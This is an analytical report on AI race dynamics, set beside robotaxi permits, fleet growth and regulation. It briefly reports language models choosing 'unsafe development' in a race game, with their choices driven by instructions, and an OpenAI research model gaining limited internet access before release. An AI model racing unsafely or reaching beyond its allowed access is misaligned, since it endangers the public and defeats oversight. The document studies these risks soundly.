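The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by rising together with the threshold. Which pattern lasts depends on λ, a single number that summarizes the hazard rate a race would bring. A firm that slows down alone loses growth of (1 − g)α. If the firms slow down together, each loses only (1 − g)(α − β), because it is spared some damage from the other's progress. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms do not stay on the threshold together. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing no longer is. Between these two values, either pattern can persist.

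Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, and with λ = 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down for a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep it racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger restrains firms because the leader's own speed determines the risk and because second place still earns profits. Tan's players have neither reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also change speed at any time, while deployment in Tan's model is final. Robotaxi companies can likewise slow down and speed up again, although most of their hazard is private. Frontier developers can pause training too, so the main remaining difference between the models is how much a developer would lose by being second.

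#### Hidden progress

Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide what they are doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose internal models become public only after a lag. Each firm paces itself, working below full speed, until it sees its rival cheat, then races forever. A longer lag weakens that deterrent because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival notices. If pacing means working at half speed and the lag is six months, that lead is worth three months of full-speed work. The length of the lag decides whether pacing lasts only when the hazard is intermediate. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is lower, and survives any lag if it is higher.

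Frontier developers can hide systems from rivals in this way by deploying them only internally. Robotaxi companies can hide less because their cars have to drive on public roads, though rivals can't see software that hasn't been installed yet. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that letting in an outside evaluator, such as the AI-testing nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag for AI companies and would also help with proposals for pacing the real industry.

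*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rival did. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two concern different uses of information. Teams that choose their level of safety only once can use information about a rival's strength to decide how much risk to take, but they can't use it to keep the rival acting safely. Firms that choose repeatedly can do both. A benchmark showing a rival just behind may make a frontier developer hurry, while an inspector's report that the rival has kept to an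 agreed limit may let it slow down. Seeing each other's conduct probably matters more for developers than seeing how they rank.

### How much the prize explains

The two remedies in the worked example were making the firm at fault pay and shrinking the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each would matter in an illustrative AI race. In the model, three developers pass through a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. More capabilities research brings the end of the takeoff sooner and improves the developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the stakes of all three.

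The starting figures come from an AI Futures Project scenario in which the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that developers in this scenario spend half their computing power on capabilities research. A common rule that served their joint profits would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a racing developer accepts it. The measure is cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) and e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. The developer demands a cut of about 8.3 percentage points in H for each month. Under the common rule, 0.25 points would be enough. The racing figure has three parts:

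- Discounting adds 0.25 points, because profits are worth less when they come later.
- The hazard externality adds 0.50 points, because each developer ignores the damage its research may do to the other two.
- The contest adds 7.5 points, because each month's delay worsens a developer's odds of winning the prize.

The formula is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much an early arrival helps. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, at which a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against one rival by about 2.5.

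The contest seems to dominate this split, partly because of how Gan built the model. Gan has no direct measurement of κ, so he or she chose the value that makes developers spend half their computing power on research. Removing one force at a time is a better test. If speed no longer helps to win the prize, but developers still ignore each other's losses, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the contest stays but each developer counts all the damage its own research may do, the chance falls to 33%. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for only 44%.

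Either remedy alone helps a lot because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the damage will accept three times as much danger for the same gain in its odds of winning. Both forces are weaker for a robotaxi company that pays for most of its crashes and competes city by city.

Gan also finds that if one developer alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. The chance rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Making all developers in the three-developer case spend 25% of their computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance to about 54%, but they offset part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75%.

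That last result appears to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that faster progress in safety favors restraint. In their model, faster progress lets firms that keep to the threshold grow faster, so they give up less by holding back, whereas in Gan's model it makes every speed less dangerous, which reduces the benefit of restraint. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger in the real industry.

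Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would advance the same frontier. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and the model ignores foreign rivals, who could also read the findings. Gan's percentages all follow from an assumed scenario, so they are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting a catastrophe.

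### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. They could see each other's earlier choices and progress.

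If both players played safe in a round, each earned 1 unit. If both played unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

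This is a private hazard, since an unsafe player endangers only its own winnings. A fully private hazard kept both firms safe in the worked example, but it may not do so here. Over the average game of nine rounds, two players who are always safe expect 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe each expect 61 units at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Yet a player who stays safe against an unsafe rival expects only 5.4, so being unsafe too is slightly better even at the highest risk. The accident in the worked example cost six times the prize, while a player in the experiment can lose only what it has earned. A company with few assets and impatient investors may be in a similar position.

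From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, which showed practically no difference (−0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect for such a large change in risk. A separate test of each person's taste for gambling did not predict unsafe play.

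The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In one of their regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than imitation. When the researchers gave each pair its own baseline, the estimate was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest regression, players who were further behind were more likely to play unsafe if both had played safe in the previous round, but this result was only just significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern seemed to reverse. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

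### Language models in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. Most models kept to a narrow set of the eleven patterns the researchers identified, while people used all of them.

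The AI models reached their choices in different ways, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. An evolutionary model of the game predicts a similar drop in unsafe play, from 99% to 2%. People barely changed their behavior between the two higher risk levels. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, the rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice.

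Instructions mattered far more than any of this. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a model has a settled attitude to racing. If a company let a model make such decisions, the model's choices would depend heavily on what the company told it.

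It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state after a move only 22% of the time. This result is weak evidence about the stronger models in the main comparison, which did not take that test.

Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of competitors, although one might expect that from the theory. Larger groups also had different payoffs, so this is not a clean test of the theory.

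### From a private hazard to a shared one

Both experiments use a private hazard, so they resemble robotaxis more than frontier AI in who bears the risk. The resemblance is partial, because a robotaxi company that is losing the race can still have a ruinous crash.

A shared hazard could raise or lower the rate of unsafe play. If one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings, staying safe would no longer protect a player from a reckless rival, so players might see no point in restraint. But each player would also have a reason to keep the other playing safely. Since they can see each other's moves, they might threaten to match unsafe play, much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. The 56% rate of unsafe play is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit for frontier developers.

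The tendency to match a rival is more likely to appear in frontier AI, because it requires only a prize and some knowledge of what the rival is doing. Developers often lack that knowledge until a model is released, so they may respond to a guess about their rivals. How much competition itself adds to the danger is still unknown, because every participant had a rival. Measuring that would require a group of participants who each play alone. Testing a shared hazard would require another group, in which both players lose their winnings if either has a setback.

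## Permit records: approval city by city and release to the whole world

The players in those models and experiments could go fast without anyone's permission, but robotaxi companies need permission to carry the public. In the United States, a state agency usually decides whether to grant it. Records from Nevada and California show that this permission can be easier to get, and much less local, than the phrase "city by city" implies.

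### Nevada: ten cars, then 5,000

Tesla applied for a Nevada permit in June 2026. According to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026), it wanted to run up to 5,000 driverless cars in its first 12 months in Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, and to serve two airports. On July 27 the Authority, a state agency, issued an interim order that allowed ten. Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, describes the conditions:

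- Area: Tesla had to stay in the Las Vegas Strip corridor, within a map that the Authority had to approve.
- Speed: it could not carry passengers on roads with a speed limit above 45 miles per hour.
- Airports: it could not pick anyone up at Harry Reid International Airport, or within a quarter of a mile of it, without permission from the airport operator and other authorities.
- Supervision: it had to provide "appropriate human supervision" and tell riders before each trip that the car was driverless.
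- Reporting: it had to report any crash, security incident or system failure within five working days, including data interruptions and cars disabled on the road.

Nevada's ten-car cap was less severe than it sounds because Tesla had few cars to put in Las Vegas. Electrek's *Nevada caps Tesla's Vegas 'Robotaxi' fleet at 10* estimated that only about 20 Teslas were running unsupervised nationwide at any one time, and attributed this to the software rather than permits.

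The Authority's spokesperson said that the ten were an interim allowance and that a hearing would settle the full request (Gioino, 2026, *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits*). Gioino suggested that the Authority was treating Tesla as it had treated Amazon's Zoox, which began in 2025 with a cap of 65 cars and free rides. In July 2026 the Authority raised Zoox's cap to 100 and let it charge fares.

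If that was the plan for Tesla, the Authority soon dropped it. On August 20, 24 days after the interim order, its commissioners unanimously approved 5,000 cars for Tesla, 1,000 for Waymo and 1,000 for Aviari, a subsidiary of Uber (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). The day before the vote, Gioino had found no information on when Tesla's rides would start, so the ten-car stage had apparently produced no evidence about carrying passengers.

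Some reports, including *Nevada Clears Tesla* (Prior, 2026), put the August total at 8,000. But the figures for each company in that article add up to 7,000, as do the official ones. Adding the 100 cars on Zoox's separate permit would bring the total only to 7,100.

The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) shows that all three caps match what the companies requested. Eric Early, the chief engineer of Tesla's Cybercab, told the hearing that 5,000 had "always been a ceiling" and that Tesla would be very satisfied to reach 2,500, or a bit more, within a year. The cap doesn't hold Tesla back, because it is about twice what the company hopes to reach in that time.

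Nevada law leaves the Authority little room to be stricter. Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *Chapter 706B* (2026), it must issue a permit within 30 days once an application is complete and the company meets the requirements. It may not apply the laws that limit the number of taxis. Local taxi companies, whose industry has about 3,530 licenses in the county, protested against Uber's application, citing Waymo's recall of nearly its whole US fleet and a federal investigation of Tesla's software. On August 14 the presiding officer refused them a hearing, partly because another operator's safety record is not a criterion for a first permit. In July the Authority had rejected essentially the same arguments against Waymo's own application.

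The officer added that Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles, not the Authority, sets requirements for the driving technology. The Authority's permit is therefore more like a business license with safety conditions than a judgment that the cars drive well.

### Two approvals in California

According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a company needs two state approvals to charge for driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. The company describes the cars' operational design domain, and the DMV must be satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk.

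The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. It requires the DMV permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan, which covers, for example, how riders find the right car and reach a human for help, and what happens if someone outside the car is hostile. To expand its area, a company goes back to the DMV, and then to the Commission's staff if the change materially affects the safety plan.

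Waymo's latest expansion started on November 21, 2025, when the California DMV enlarged its permitted area. Until then Waymo had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles. The new area covers the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists freeways, all speed limits and all hours of the day as permitted, with widespread snow or ice on the road as the main exclusion.

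Waymo filed that letter with the Commission on January 28, 2026. Two San Diego bodies protested, and 29 organizations and individuals wrote in support. On May 1 the staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later, and the staff approved the expansion on August 14, which was 266 days after the DMV's decision and 198 days after Waymo's filing. The Commission's account of Waymo's four filings gives these times:

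| What the filing covered | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless service in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San Jose | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

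Approval did not get steadily faster as Waymo gained experience. The latest filing took almost as long to approve as the first, perhaps because it covered much more ground, and Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San Diego while it waited. Unlike in Tesla's case in Nevada, waiting for the permit seems to have held the company back.

San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as Waymo's cars had blocked streets during San Francisco's power outage. It also wanted local governments to have a say in whether robotaxis come to their communities. The Commission's staff ruled both points out of scope because road safety is the DMV's responsibility and local control is a matter for a separate rulemaking.

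In April 2026 the California DMV gave officials more power over companies that already have permits. Police can now cite a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars don't comply.

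Nevada regulates more lightly. Its transportation authority can suspend a permit only for a willful violation that endangers the public in a way unrelated to the state's law on the driving technology, and it can fine a company at most $100,000 per violation. Texas passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 2807, requiring companies to get state authorization before they run driverless cars commercially. Electrek's claim that Texas and Florida have little or no regulation is therefore overstated for Texas.

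Cities don't decide whether robotaxis can operate in Nevada or California. The Nevada Revised Statutes forbid local governments to require their own permits, with an exception for airports. Clark County told Gioino that robotaxis directly affect its fire department, business licensing and airport, although it doesn't authorize them. In California, one decision opened an area with dozens of cities to robotaxis.

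Robotaxis therefore expand city by city in large part because the companies choose to. Waymo told the Commission that its technology is "highly transferable" but that it completes a validation process in each new area before driving there without a human. It would presumably keep doing this without the permit requirement, because a car that misreads a local junction can kill someone. An AI developer has much less reason to retest a model before offering it in another country.

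### How governments control frontier releases

The US government has no permit system for frontier models, but it has begun to act as if it did. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events and concludes that they amount to a licensing system in practice.

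A company that applies for a Nevada permit can read the requirements in the statute, but AI developers have less information about what the government requires. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration would not disclose how its AI testing framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A developer that doesn't know the criteria for withdrawing a model can't easily plan its safety work to meet them. It may put more effort into staying on good terms with officials.

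Three proposals in Congress would put such powers into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes them as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which makes it the closest to a robotaxi permit.
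- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

California and the European Union have binding rules for AI developers, but these rely mainly on disclosure and don't require a developer to get approval before a release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

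### What a permit does

A robotaxi permit can do four separate jobs, and frontier AI has a good substitute for some of them but not for others.

#### Capping exposure

A cap on the number of cars limits how many people a faulty system can hurt before anyone notices the fault. The federal government sets such caps too. According to Gioino, Zoox's cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so the US road safety regulator exempted them from several vehicle standards, but only for two years and up to 2,500 cars nationwide.

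A low cap also makes the fault harder to find. Suppose a defect causes one serious crash every 10 million miles, and each robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year. Ten cars would drive 600,000 miles a year and have such a crash about once in 17 years. A fleet of 5,000 would drive 300 million miles a year and have about 30. A regulator could watch ten cars for a year, see nothing wrong and approve 5,000 with the defect still in place. Nevada raised its cap from ten to 5,000 in one step. Raising a cap in several steps would help, since each step would add miles while the possible harm was still limited.

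The AI equivalent is to release a model to a few customers first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. This may be better than a small fleet at finding faults, because a few thousand users can send a model millions of requests within days. But it is worse at limiting harm, because a single car can hit only so many people, while one user with a dangerous enough model might start an epidemic or attack many computers at once. For that kind of harm, who gets access matters more than how many people do, so checking customers' identities and purposes is a closer substitute for a fleet cap than limiting the number of customers.

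#### Confining a failure to one place

Tesla's interim order limited its cars, and therefore any crash, to a few miles of Las Vegas. The wider August permits still have boundaries, which a company can't change without the Authority's prior approval. If the cars do badly within those boundaries, people in Reno are no worse off, and officials elsewhere can learn from it.

A frontier developer can refuse to sell a model in some countries, but this protects those countries only from their own users. Someone elsewhere can still use the model to attack computers in those countries or spread false claims there. If the model's weights are open, people in those countries can also download and run it themselves.

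A workable boundary for a model might be a limit on what it can access. A hospital, for instance, can let a model summarize records without letting it order drugs, and a company can run an agent on a machine with no internet connection. These limits resemble the operating boundaries that Cummings wants regulators to set, but the customer usually chooses them, and another customer may choose differently. Of the four jobs, setting boundaries is the one most clearly missing in frontier AI.

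#### Forcing disclosure

A company that wants a permit has a reason to answer questions. Waymo answered the California staff within two weeks, since it could not start charging for rides in the new areas until it had satisfied them. Nevada gets less information through its permits. Once Tesla's interim order is replaced, the statute itself requires crash reports only 7 and 13 months after the permit, and those reports are confidential.

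Of the robotaxi records, permit records have the closest equivalent in frontier AI. California's act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

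The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Both laws use training compute to decide which models to cover, which is a rough way to identify the dangerous ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's duty to publish a report at release would probably not apply to those models, although the state's wider duties apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Robotaxi permits don't have this gap, because a driverless car needs one however little compute the company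 used to train its software.

Disclosure also affects the race between companies, but only if rivals can see it. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that companies find it easier to hold back when they learn quickly what the others are doing. They can learn this from published frameworks and release reports, but not from confidential reports or secret early access, though these may still help the government.

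#### Allowing withdrawal

A government that issues a permit can take it away, and the company knows in advance the circumstances in which that might happen. The threat can therefore affect what the company does long before any official acts on it. The threat is weaker in Nevada than in California, because a fault in the driving software would seldom count as a willful violation.

The export-control order shows that a government can also get a hosted model off the market quickly. In the EU, the European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of this works on an open-weight model that people have already copied.

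Withdrawing a model is also less targeted than suspending a robotaxi permit. If California suspended Waymo's permit, its cars could keep operating in Phoenix, and riders in San Francisco could take a taxi. Withdrawing a model can disrupt the work of everyone who has come to rely on it, including hospitals and software companies. Officials may therefore hesitate longer to withdraw a model than to suspend a fleet, or, as in June, act and then reverse themselves within three weeks.

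### One version of the software in every car

Permits are local, but a robotaxi company uses the same software in many places. In Las Vegas, the taxi companies cited Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes to oppose Uber's application. The recall was a weak argument against Uber, but it does show how far one fault can spread, since Waymo's cars had the same defect in every state that had separately given it permission.

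A permit can keep cars out of the situations that trigger a defect. Cars limited to roads of 45 miles per hour or less would never have reached a closed freeway lane, so the fault would have done no harm. This works only if the regulator happens to exclude the right situation. It doesn't help if ordinary city streets can trigger the fault, or if the permit covers all roads, speeds and hours, as Waymo's now does in California.

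Robotaxis are therefore more like frontier models than they appear from the permit maps. In both industries, a company develops one system and makes many copies, all with the same weaknesses. A national check that covers the software wherever it runs is better suited to a shared defect than local permits are. In the United States, the national check for cars is the recall, which comes after the failure.

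The equivalent for models would be an evaluation of each version, which the early-access framework and the bills in Congress would all provide in some form. Models are harder to evaluate than robotaxis because they have no operational design domain to narrow the search for faults. A model also has many users around the world, and one of them will probably trigger a hidden fault soon after release.

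Local permits limited how many people encountered a bad version of the robotaxi software and the variety of roads it drove on, but they never kept that version from spreading. This weakens the lesson people might take from robotaxis that frontier AI needs an equally local control, and it is hard to see what such a control could be.

### Harm before release

Requiring a permit to release an AI model can't prevent harm the model does before release. Robotaxis have to be tested on public roads during development, so regulators can require companies to get permission before testing begins. Between July 2019 and August 2023, Waymo went through four California Public Utilities Commission programs, from pilot rides to paid rides without a driver, and it needed approval for each. California's DMV also regulates testing.

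A frontier AI developer can train a model, test it and use it for months without any comparable approval. In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A law requiring approval for release would not have applied, because OpenAI wasn't releasing the model.

Some existing rules do cover models that a company hasn't released. California's act requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it, which can be well before release. Waymo had to wait for California's approval, but these rules only require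 developers to inform officials.

Checks at release could even lengthen the stage before release. While Waymo waited 198 days, it earned no fares from the new areas. An AI developer waiting for approval also loses revenue, but it can meanwhile use the finished model internally to write code and run experiments for the next one. Its rivals might not know how capable the finished model is until it is approved. A long approval process could therefore protect the public from the current model while the developer used it to get further ahead.

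The draft SAFE AI Act tries to address this by putting evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a model before anyone proposes to release it. Another approach would be to require permission earlier, such as before a very large training run or before a developer lets a new model work on its successor. That would be closer to how California treats robotaxi tests. It would also be harder to enforce, because a regulator can see a driverless car on the street but would need access to a developer's computers to know that a training run had begun.

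## Fleet figures and company accounts: how fast each product spreads

After a robotaxi company gets a permit for an area, it still has to supply the cars. Robotaxis spread more slowly than AI because, once the product exists, a robotaxi company must spend more and wait longer to reach each additional user or country. People often say instead that robotaxis spread slowly because they need capital, while AI spreads at once because it is software, but company accounts show that frontier AI needs far more capital.

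### Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. In October, Waymo served 15 cities in eight states and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week. The targets come from people familiar with the plans, and Waymo may not be committed to them.

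To meet the 2027 target, Waymo would have to grow its fleet fivefold in about 1.2 years. That is a factor of about 3.8 per year (5^(1/1.2)), so the fleet would double roughly every six months.

The recent pace is much slower. Axios put the fleet at 3,500 in June, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives a range of 4,000 to 4,500 for October, so Waymo added about 30 to 60 cars a week over that period. Reaching 8,000 by New Year would take nearly 400 a week, which looks unlikely unless the cars were already built and waiting. The 12,000 cars planned for 2027 come to about 230 a week, which is more plausible because Hyundai says it will build tens of thousands of robotaxis for Waymo, and the Chinese carmaker Geely already supplies Waymo's newest model, the Ojai.

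Money is probably not the main obstacle. In February, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced that investors had put in $16 billion, at a valuation of $126 billion. In October the company borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. It had sought a little over $3 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, and it reportedly pays 5.25 percentage points more than the benchmark interest rate. That margin alone costs about $260 million a year, so the lenders evidently see some risk. Still, the loan comes to about $310,000 for each of the 16,000 extra cars.

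Waymo may be buying cars faster than it can fill them. Its California cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, according to Hubbard. They had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new territory, or that the suspension of freeway driving left the cars badly spread out. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. But rides recovered to a record 1.53 million in September, or about 357,000 a week.

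Estimates of the national total vary widely. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) estimates 4 million by scaling up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area. But if the Bay Area figure were right, the state's count for September would leave only about 130,000 rides for the rest of California, even though Waymo had more than 900 cars in Los Angeles alone. The usual estimate of a little over 500,000 a week, or about 2.2 million a month, is more plausible.

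Herger's city-by-city breakdown of the fleet, from Bloomberg, is more useful. It shows that roughly 2,100 of Waymo's 3,800 cars were in California at the start of September. Those cars averaged about 170 rides a week each. If the national total was 500,000 rides a week, cars elsewhere averaged only about half as many, though a higher total would narrow the gap. Waymo seems to need time in a new city to find riders as well as to add cars.

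### What a new city requires

Before opening in a city, Waymo sends out cars with human drivers to map the streets in detail. It then tests its software there, first with a person at the wheel and later without one. Meanwhile, it needs a depot with chargers, staff to clean the cars and plug them in, and people who can help a stuck car remotely. It also needs cars in that city, because a car in Phoenix can't pick up a rider in Tampa.

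When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, tens of thousands of people had already signed up, Compton reported, but Herger's figures put only dozens of cars in each city. Even at the California rate, 50 cars would provide about 8,500 rides a week.

Remote help also grows with the fleet. Waymo's staff assisted its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Across all its markets, Waymo drives about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If the California rate holds elsewhere, staff help its cars about 2,700 times a day. A fleet five times as large would need help more than 13,000 times a day, unless the software needed it less often.

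Waymo can expand quickly inside a city it already serves. The five extensions that Lambert described in October added nearly 250 square miles within a week, about a sixth of the area Waymo had covered at the start of September. This is close to how software spreads, because the company has done the testing and only has to change the map. But the same cars must cover more ground, so riders may wait longer.

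Robotaxi services take years to expand abroad. In February, Waymo was preparing for more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. By October it had added about nine, all in the United States, and was still testing in London and Tokyo. It plans to open in Munich in 2027 and Singapore in 2028.

### Frontier AI costs more

Alphabet pays for the expansion of both robotaxis and AI. It spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Most of this went on servers, networks and data centers for AI. At that rate, Alphabet's capital spending takes about 38 days to exceed the $21 billion that Waymo raised in 2026. Alphabet has also made commitments worth $1.08 trillion that extend past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

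Anthropic sells little besides AI. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on much more growth.

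Robotaxis need more money relative to revenue than frontier AI does, so they might seem the more capital-intensive business if we looked only at losses. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the quarter on revenue of $372 million, or about $5.50 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, or about three cents per dollar. Other Bets also includes several smaller ventures, so Waymo's own ratio could be better or worse.

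The large sums involved in AI may make it harder for developers to slow down. Waymo can order fewer cars next year if its service in a city does badly, but an AI developer that has promised to buy computing for many years needs revenue to pay for it. A pause would cut that revenue without necessarily reducing what the developer owes. How far Anthropic could slow down depends on which commitments it can cancel or resell.

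The data centers this money buys are also more flexible than a fleet. A data center in Virginia can serve users in Brazil in the afternoon and in Japan at night, so the developer doesn't need a new building for each country it enters. When a better model is ready, the same machines can run it.

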